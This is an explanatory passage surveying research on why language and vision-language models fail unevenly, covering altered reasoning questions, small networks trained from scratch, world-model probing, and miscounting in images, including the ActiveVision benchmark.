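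*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new remarks. GPT-5.5 then judged which of them could not affect the answer. It rejected, for example, a note that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study when all 945 remarks were used, but by at most two percentage points with the 117 that GPT-5.5 approved, a drop that could be chance.

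The version of GPT-4o tested here was already available in 2024, so newer training cannot explain why it scored so much higher than the 63.1% in the table. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from remarks that a careful reader would also have used. One weakness of the filter is that a language model judging relevance may throw out exactly the remarks that mislead language models. Claude Opus kept 36% of the remarks and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, but the drop was close to zero with either judge.

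Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error. The small kiwis still count toward the total. In another original question, Liam needs to work out what to pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Template matching remains a good explanation for such cases, but nobody knows how many of the original questions were as clear as these.

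### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Before these studies, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had changed the rules of a task instead of its names or numbers. Its simplest example was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The procedure is the same as in ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the sum 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so you write another 0 and carry 1, which becomes the first digit of 100.

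The researchers tested the models on 11 tasks, each with a default version and at least one altered version, which they called counterfactual. One altered version used a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In others, the models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or find chords for a guitar with a retuned string.

A model might fail such a task because it did not understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension checks. For base 9, they asked for the number that comes after a given one. This tests whether the model knows when to carry, without requiring it to add.

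Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the default ones. They concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on habits that worked only under the usual rules. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern that year with common and rare ciphers. This pattern fits template matching better than the simplest kind of contamination, since a model that had only memorised answers should do no better than chance under a new rule. But people would also be slower in base 9, so a gap alone does not distinguish the models from people.

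All four models are now more than three years old, and later tests use harder questions. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the prompt states everything the model needs. *Executable Counterfactuals* adds problems in which the model must first work backwards to a fact the prompt leaves out. For instance, to say what a shopper would have paid for a different basket, it might first have to infer the discount from the bill. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on word problems that didn't require this step and 68.6% on those that did.

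*The Illusion of What If* (2026), which reports the newest results, tests how well models trace the consequences of an imaginary premise in a long, free-form answer. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Both did better on scientific and technical premises than on others. The score covers both how complete an answer is and whether its causal steps are sound, so a model can lose marks for leaving out a consequence, which is a milder fault than getting a sum wrong in base 9.

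### The car wash question

In early 2026, a question from the social network Mastodon spread widely: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question differs in only one condition from an ordinary one, such as whether to walk or drive 50 metres to buy milk, where walking would be good advice.

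*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the base-9 tasks) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions of this general kind. Each asks for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible, and includes numbers meant to draw the model into calculating. For instance, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and not go on to answer as if it did not exist.

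Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. Eight models avoided less than 30%, and the lowest, MiniMax-M2.7, avoided 8.8%. The more numbers a question contained, the more often the models failed.

Wu and colleagues selected questions that caused failures, so these rates do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. They had language models write candidate questions, tested these on a strong reasoning model, and kept the ones that it got wrong and that read naturally. If the model answered a question correctly, they rewrote the question to hide the trap better. The results do show that such failures are still easy to find in models from April 2026.

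The models failed in two ways. GLM-5.1 answered 28.6% of the questions without objection, and in another 44.0% it pointed out the problem and then answered anyway. Wu and colleagues took failures of the second kind from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but the framing of the task suppressed it.

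For these cases the conclusion is almost guaranteed, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The researchers did not repeat the procedure on the silent failures, which are a harder test and were about three times as common as the others for Claude Opus 4.6. A second experiment provides better evidence. Wu and colleagues gave two models the whole benchmark again, with a general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible. Both avoided many more traps, although the instruction contained no facts about spoons or banknotes. This points to elicitation failure. But SaliTrap consists entirely of traps, so it cannot show whether a model with this instruction would also object to sensible requests.

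Elicitation failure and template matching can both be true here. A short distance usually means that walking is best, and a model that follows this pattern may never use what it knows about car washes. Jo's two small studies suggest how a prompt can stop a model from following the pattern. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 attempts at the car wash question, with the distance changed to 100 metres. It passed 17 times out of 20 when the prompt made it write down the situation and the task before recommending anything, but only 6 times when the prompt instead supplied facts, such as that the car was parked in the driveway.

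In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 attempts with the same short prompt. Jo then put the same instructions inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. Accuracy fell to 0% with one version of that prompt and 30% with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the situation and the task, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so reasoning it writes after the answer can't change what it has already written.

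## What do small models trained from scratch reveal about where gaps come from?

On the car wash question, some models wrote down a relevant fact but gave advice that didn't take it into account. Researchers rarely get such a clear clue. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) points out that, in a large model, researchers seldom know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the network computes them, uses them and keeps them as training continues. An intermediate quantity is something the answer depends on but does not contain, such as the digit you carry in a long addition.

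Some researchers therefore start with random weights and train a network on a task whose rules they wrote themselves. They can then list every intermediate quantity, and they know exactly what the training data contained. Training such a network can also be cheap. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, spent under $200 on training a model to complete programs in a language they had invented. It scored 100% on simple integer arithmetic, while GPT-5 scored 95%. The comparison favored the small model, because only it had trained on that language, but when a model is this good at its own task, its failures can be worth explaining.

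### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) turns this game into a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that means "solved". The first 16 tokens of a sequence describe the starting board. Each move after that is written as one token naming the tile that moves, which is enough because only one square is empty.

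Bhatia trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next token in a conventional program's solutions to a million random boards, without giving it the rules. Before training, most of the network's moves were impossible. After training, it copied the program's moves exactly on 2,996 of 3,000 random boards that were not in the training data, solved two more by another route, and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

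Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a solved board, where the right answer was a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The explanation lies in the training data. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so probably none of the million training puzzles started from such a board. Yet every solution in the data passes through a board one move from the end, and the network finishes correctly when it reaches that point by its own moves. A person would see the same board in both cases, but the network receives only the starting position and the moves since then, not the current board. A nearly solved board at the start is therefore a very different input from one at the end of a long game.

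### A tiny average error can hide a large one

Bhatia's experiment shows which boards the network fails on, but not what it computes internally. Tsiokos designed a pair of linked tasks to find out. The lower task is addition. Each board has five slots, and each of four records adds an amount to one slot, giving five sums.

The upper task is to predict what kind of board comes next, and it depends only on the first slot. The sum is measured in twelfths. A sum of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything in between makes it "neutral". A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was. When the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. When it is on, the probabilities are ¼, ¼ and ½. A good predictor must therefore classify the current board and keep track of the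 switch.

Tsiokos trained recurrent networks, which read their input in steps and carry a memory forward, on the upper task alone. Each had about 40,000 weights, and Tsiokos ran the training three times with different random starting weights. He measured the results in two ways, comparing the true probabilities *p* with the network's predictions *q*:

- Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. Tsiokos averaged it over 60,000 positions in ordinary sequences.
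- Total variation, ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|, is the most by which the prediction can misjudge the probability of any event. Tsiokos took the largest value from 576 specially constructed histories, each with a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones.

The average divergence was at most 0.0003 bits, far below Tsiokos's pass mark of 0.01. But the largest total variation was between 0.250 and 0.256, more than twelve times the limit of 0.02. A simple predictor that ignored history had a much higher average divergence, 0.0135 bits, but its largest total variation was smaller, at 0.188.

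These results are compatible because average divergence gives rare cases very little weight. Suppose the switch is on, but the network predicts as if it were off. The total variation is ½(¼ + 0 + ¼) = 0.25, about the size of the error Tsiokos found. The divergence is ¼ log₂(½) + ½ log₂(2) = 0.25 bits. If the network did this at one position in a thousand and was perfect everywhere else, its average divergence would be only 0.00025 bits. Long runs of neutral boards are much rarer. Each board has a ¼ chance of being neutral, so the chance of eight in a row is 1 in 65,536.

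### Partly learned intermediate quantities

Tsiokos probed the networks' internals to measure how much of the lower task they had learned. After training, a probe could read the first slot's sum correctly on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before. For the other four slots, accuracy fell to 5–10%. When Tsiokos changed the upper task to require all five sums, probes could read all five. He concludes that a network learns an uneven version of the lower task, shaped by what the upper task requires, and that this explains part of its unevenness on the upper task.

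The four neglected slots can't have caused the errors, because the upper task never uses them. There is better evidence about the first slot. Tsiokos tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they treated 58, 328 and 87 boards as the wrong kind. Most of these boards had a first sum within one twelfth of a cutoff, where a slightly wrong sum changes the category. But of the 42 histories with large errors that he examined, only 20 coincided with a misread board. Three involved the network's memory, and he could not explain the other 19.

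He also tested whether having the sums was enough. The first three rows of the table are for networks that also learned to output the sums, and the last two are for networks that received the exact sums as input.

| How the sums reached the prediction | Misread boards in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| Learned sums, not connected to the prediction | 331, 725, 637 |
| Fixed copy of the learned sums, connected | 259, 69, 58 |
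| Learned sums, connected while still training | 117, 43, 39 |
| Exact sums, as numbers | 317, 121, 10 |
| Exact sums, with a separate input for each value | 0, 0, 2 |

A network may learn a quantity without using it, and the quantity's form can matter as much as its accuracy. Further training can also destroy what the network learned. Tsiokos took a network that computed the sums correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it on the prediction alone. After one update, the three runs computed the sums correctly in 393, 5 and 518 cases. Much smaller updates did slight damage at first, and blocking the prediction's training signal from reaching the sums prevented any damage.

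### Multiplication and the missing running total

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that networks learn pieces of a procedure without the whole, based on large existing models rather than small new ones. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59%. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the kinds of problems it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every step of the working.

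To see why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph whose nodes are the intermediate results. Problems the model solved tended to share more pieces of this graph with its training examples than problems it got wrong. On four-digit by two-digit products, which the model had not practised, 82.3% of its correct answers contained at least one mistake in the working. They concluded that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculations instead of applying a general procedure.

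They also argued that errors compound over many steps. If a model gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability 1 − *ε*, it gets them all right with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step calculation succeeds only 37% of the time. This is a serious problem for a model that never checks its work, but much less so for one that can detect and correct its mistakes.

Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Trained only on questions and answers, a two-layer transformer got less than 1% of four-digit multiplication problems right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The two-layer model reached 100% when its training examples at first included the intermediate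 steps, which the researchers then gradually removed.

The two networks differed in how well they represented an intermediate quantity, the total at each digit position including the carry. To multiply 12 by 34, you first write down 2 × 4 = 8. For the tens, you add 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 to get 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. For the hundreds, 1 × 3 plus the carried 1 makes 4, and the answer is 408. Each total determines both that position's digit and the next carry. Probes could read these totals much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one, which had learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the middle ones.

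Bai and colleagues then went back to ordinary training and added a penalty whenever a simple readout of the activations got the running total wrong. The network learned to multiply without seeing any written working, so it was already large enough, but ordinary training had not led it to the right procedure. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of digits. When the digits' products were laid out on a two-dimensional grid, a network with only 321 weights was enough.

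### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Sutskever argues that predicting text well requires a model of the world behind it. This idea is hard to test on internet text but easier to test on simulated planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

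If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have been easy to teach it about force. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on many more systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

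These results show that the network's predictions of force did not follow Newton's law. They do not mean that the network contained five strange laws, because a formula search always returns something. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always produced legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. As with Tsiokos's first slot, the network had learned mainly what its training task required.

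In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit result to choices in the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. When their network was given 100 past positions, it represented the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, in line with Kepler's account of orbits. When it was given only two, probes could recover the force from it with an R² of about 0.999.

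A transformer can represent Newtonian force, but Liu and colleagues limited its input to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The network given more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training did not favor Newton's approach. Reading a force with a probe is also an easier test than having the network apply it to a new task.

The method of testing can change how much a model appears to have learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained transformers on routes through Manhattan written as lists of turns. A model trained on shortest routes succeeded on 99% of trips, but its success rate fell to 6% when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. A model trained on random walks did much better on the same test, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs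 was still tangled, and they concluded that the model had not learned the city's layout.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. Probing methods identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model's next move suited the new location in 93% of 200 cases, so the model was using the map. Its mistakes came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position, especially when the taxi had driven a long way and was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary data but 5.4% in the test. Strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

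This corrects the earlier conclusion for the random-walk model but not for the one trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. The same kind of wrong turn can therefore come from a bad map or from poor use of a good one. Only the random-walk model learned a good map, because its training data covered enough out-of-the-way parts of the city.

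### Do the findings apply to frontier models?

Tsiokos calls checking whether his result holds in larger systems "a test to run", and there are good reasons to expect differences. Bhatia's network had probably never started from an easy board, whereas a frontier model's training text is full of easy sums and simple questions. So a lack of easy examples is a poor explanation for frontier models' failures on common tasks, but a better one for their failures on altered riddles, which are rare in ordinary text. Frontier models can also write down a running total or the current state of a board, while most of these small networks had to keep such things in their activations. Developers also train frontier models further on problems with checkable answers, which might repair a partly learned procedure or damage one, as happened in Tsiokos's experiment with the sums.

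Some evidence suggests that these findings carry over to large models. The far larger models in Datta and colleagues' letter-counting study gave wrong answers even when probes could read the right count, much as Tsiokos's networks failed to use sums they had learned. Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of the orbit test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems and the force at ten of those positions, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law. The test was small, the models are now more than a year old, and the missing label made the task harder.

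*Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on a much larger scale, but about network design rather than failures. It describes 64 training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights, done to check whether lessons from models below 100 million weights hold in realistic training. Two of the designs it recommends came from the small models. The largest model in these runs is still far smaller than frontier models.

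The best evidence against a simple carry-over from small models to large ones comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments that they have to work out for themselves. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test), and beat human performance on 96% of the levels. As it played, Astra wrote a compact symbolic description of each environment, including the positions of the parts and what each control did. The orbit and taxi networks had no way to write such notes. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

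## Why do models that describe an image well miscount what is in it?

A model can describe an image from its general content alone, but to count, it has to find every object, tell neighbouring objects apart, and include each one once. "Coffee mugs on a table, some of them steaming" accurately describes the picture in *Humanity's First Exam*, but leaves out how many mugs at the front have no steam. Photographs are also harder to put into words than the ARC-AGI-3 environments, on each of which GPT-6 Astra kept written notes as it played.

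Researchers have three main explanations for the miscounts. The part of the model that processes the image may lose the detail. The language model may receive the detail but answer with the usual number. Or the model may not check its answer against the image.

### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model resizes an image before cutting it into patches. One common design from 2023 used images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Shrinking a large photograph to this size can blur a bird's thin leg into the grass behind it, and later steps cannot recover the lost detail.

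The image encoder processes the patches next. Many encoders are versions of CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. A caption such as "geese on a lake" doesn't include the number of geese, so training on it does little to make the encoder record that there are seven.

The layer after the encoder passes the encoder's output to the language model as visual tokens. Some designs merge neighbouring patches here to save computation, which can blur small objects together. But using more tokens does not always help. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content that people can find by zooming out. The models missed this content at high resolution but recognised it once the researchers shrank the image. The models succeeded when the relevant region covered 6 or 10 consecutive tokens and failed when it covered 666.

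The language model processes the visual tokens together with the question, and its attention mechanism lets each token draw on earlier ones. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that the tokens of a request such as "describe the image" store global information about the picture. That may be enough for a good description, but a count also depends on the details of each object.

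Finally, the model gives a probability to each possible answer. The argument that McCoy and colleagues made about ciphers applies here too:

P(count | image) ∝ P(image | count) × P(count)

For a dog's legs, the second factor overwhelmingly favours four. Clear visual evidence of a fifth leg should outweigh it, but if the earlier steps have weakened that evidence, the model may still answer "four".

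### Earlier failures of machine vision

Image classifiers made strange mistakes before anyone attached them to language models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described subtly altered photographs that became known as adversarial examples. They kept a network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to a photograph's pixels that would produce a wrong label. The network labeled one altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Other networks often mislabeled the same altered pictures, including some networks trained on different data.

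A year later, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed an explanation, which is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a unit in the network computes Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, where the *x*'s are pixel values and the *w*'s are weights. If an attacker moves every pixel value by *ε* in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If *ε* is 0.01 and the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, the sum rises by about 15, although no pixel has changed noticeably.

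Ordinary training can produce errors that, unlike adversarial examples, no one has to search for. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People still recognized the cat, but standard classifiers tended to label the picture an elephant. Texture was enough to label most of the training photographs, so the networks could do so without learning much about shape.

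CLIP could also be misled by writing in an image. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Captions often repeat words that are visible in a picture, so relying on those words can help a network trained to match pictures with captions.

By 2024, chatbots could describe complicated photographs. The paper *Vision language models are blind* tested them on much simpler pictures, with questions such as whether two circles overlapped and how many times two lines crossed. According to *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on these tests averaged 58.07%, and the models counted better when the objects were further apart. This suggests that part of the difficulty was telling neighbouring objects apart.

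### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

Vo and colleagues tested whether models count what an image shows or recall what is usual. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog, a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe or an extra row to a chessboard. They checked every image by hand and rejected any that were debatable. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. But their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of test image, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the usual one.

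On animals with an extra leg, the models were right 2.12% of the time. They did better on shoe logos (17.57%) than on car logos (0.44%), perhaps because a logo takes up less of a picture of a car. If so, the models may be losing small details, but making the images larger or smaller had little effect. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%. Asking the models to double-check their answers helped only slightly, and showing them examples of altered animals did not help.

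Vo and colleagues also tested models on invented grids, which had no familiar answer to recall. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a pattern, but the researchers changed one cell and asked about it. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern. The models seem to fill in a likely answer based on the rest of the picture as well as on general knowledge.

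Optical illusions gave a similar result. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. All five models could name the illusion and give the textbook answer. When the researchers altered such illusions so that the textbook answer was wrong, the models still gave it 78% of the time. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise found that many models kept the same answer when the picture changed. A model can therefore score well on famous illusions without comparing anything in the image.

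Some of these questions were hard for people under time limits, with scores ranging from about 45% to 96%. The newer *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) fixes this problem with 554 pairs of pictures, each showing a familiar subject with the usual number of some part and then with a different number. Most of the numbers are small, and the altered parts are fully visible. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds and answered a multiple-choice question. Their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Using the majority answer hides individual mistakes, but the task was clearly easy.

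The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. On the altered pictures, 77% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of parts, and they should have been more spread out if poor counting were the only cause. Counting ability still mattered, since accuracy fell from 69% when the altered picture showed two parts to 20% when it showed seven or more.

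The models were especially likely to miss a removed part. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with something missing, compared with 22–36% of those with something added. Giving the usual number makes sense for ordinary photographs, because a dog with three visible legs usually has a fourth behind them. But when Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what they saw, the models' average score on altered pictures rose by just 4.3 points.

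The researchers had switched off reasoning for these tests. Switching it on for four of the models added 3.8 points on average.

### Does the model lose the detail or ignore it?

If the encoder loses the fifth leg, its output should contain no information about that leg. Vo and colleagues trained probes on that output, and the probes gave the correct number of legs 95.26% of the time. This is strong evidence against the first explanation, but every picture with an odd number of legs was edited, so a probe could do well by detecting traces of the editing.

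Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made the same comparison for tasks other than counting. One task gives the model a point on an object and asks which of four points in another picture corresponds to it. Another asks about depth. The researchers answered these questions directly from the encoder's vectors, without using the language model, and did far better than the complete vision-language models, which were often close to chance. They then tested three possible reasons:

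- The visual information might fade as it passes through the model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so it did not.
- The wording of the prompt might be at fault. Training the best possible opening for the prompt helped only a little.
- The language model might not use the information. Fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the layer between them.

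*Hidden in plain sight* therefore places the bottleneck in the language model. The probe and fine-tuning results together make a good case for this in the open models studied. Fine-tuning alone would be weaker evidence, because the language model is usually the largest part and so has the most capacity to learn a new task. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, also found that CLIP's output contains information that a language model can readily use, despite CLIP's known limitations.

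A model can retain information about each object in an image and still attach it to the wrong object. If a picture shows a red cup and a blue plate, the model must represent which color belongs to which object. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to visual concepts. Pushing the activations along one of these directions could make a model treat a red flower as blue. Where the directions for different concepts overlapped, models tended to make particular errors. A probe for a single property might miss this kind of confusion.

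Alzahrani and colleagues looked for what makes a model fall back on the number of parts an animal usually has. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture is enough to trigger the error. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

They also found that, in one small model, the parts to be counted received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in another 19.6% more. To test whether attention made the difference, they increased it directly. A token with attention score *z* gets a share of attention proportional to e^*z*, so adding log 2 to the score doubles the token's weight relative to the others. Doubling or tripling the relative weight of the relevant part of the image raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even though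 the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that models often attend to the right region of an image even when they give the wrong answer. Highlighting the regions that the model's deeper layers already attended to improved accuracy without any training, so a model can fail to use information in a region it attends to.

For familiar things with a few parts, then, the evidence favours the second explanation, but that explanation is incomplete. People scored 48 points higher than the models on Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures, and none of these changes recovered more than about five points. Perhaps the language model receives only scattered evidence of the fifth leg and has never learned to turn that evidence into a count. Similarly, Datta and colleagues' probes may have assembled letter counts that the network itself never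 computed.

### ActiveVision and tasks that need more than one look

A person counting mugs moves their eyes from one to the next. Most vision-language models encode an image once, before they start to answer. The visual tokens stay available, so a model could still shift its attention among them as it writes, but its saying that it did is poor evidence. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites research in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so, or described images that were not there.

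*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark released in July 2026 that tests the third explanation through models' answers. It has 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks. All the tasks use irregular shapes, positions and paths, so that no short description of the picture contains the answer.

To make each test item, a program draws random shapes or curves and records the exact answer. The image generator GPT-image-2 then redraws the sketch as a realistic scene. Tangled loops become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. Redrawing could have broken a line or added a shape, but three people who did the whole test averaged 96.1%, so the recorded answers must almost always have stayed correct. The table shows results without tools for each of the three task families.

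| Family | What the tasks require | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed scanning (5 tasks) | Counting many scattered regions, shapes or loops | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 95% |
| Sequential traversal (5 tasks) | Following a path and reporting where it leads or what it passes | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 100% |
| Visual attribute transfer (7 tasks) | Matching or comparing shapes in different parts of the picture | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 94% |

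GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 10.6%, and Fable 5 scored 3.5%. GPT-5.5 got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. With only five items per task, a zero is weak evidence about that task, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five about one time in twenty. The overall score is more reliable, and treating the 85 items as a random sample puts GPT-5.5's true rate between roughly 6% and 19%, far below the human score. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because the top model got only seven more items right than the bottom one.

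Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. It also scored 2.4% without the image, so with no reasoning, the image did not improve its accuracy.

The models made different errors on different kinds of task. When counting objects, they undercounted, and by more as the number of objects grew. On three tasks that required an ordered list of what a path passed, most answers went wrong within the first two steps, and none was completely correct. When asked which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 at medium effort and above missed every real difference. It also never reported a false one, because it nearly always answered "none".

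Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, the ability to keep returning to an image to form and check hypotheses. Their results fit this but do not prove it, because they recorded the models' answers and not what the models attended to. A model that returned to the visual tokens many times would fail in the same way if those tokens did not distinguish one rope from another. The early failures in path-following raise this possibility, since a model that only failed to check its work should get further before losing the path.

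### When a model can write its own vision code

A model with tools can also examine an image by cropping and enlarging a region, or by writing a program to count things. Zhang and colleagues gave the ActiveVision items to three coding agents, which are models set up to write and run code by themselves. Claude Code with Fable 5 solved 50.6%, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item, compared with about half a minute for a person.

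Code helped most with comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. Following paths stayed difficult, and of those 25 items Fable 5 solved 10, Opus 4.8 three and GPT-5.5 one. No agent solved any item that asked for the number of closed loops in a tangle.

A sound method can give the wrong count when a program misreads the image. In one task, an agent had to count the enclosed regions in a network of lines laid over cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, Euler's formula gives this number as edges − junctions + 1. The picture had 77 edges and 68 junctions, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent's program confused the lines with cracks between the stones, found 67 edges and 56 junctions, and returned 12. In another case, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path through a maze. The agent looked at the resulting picture and accepted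 it, although a person would have seen at a glance that the route crossed a hedge.

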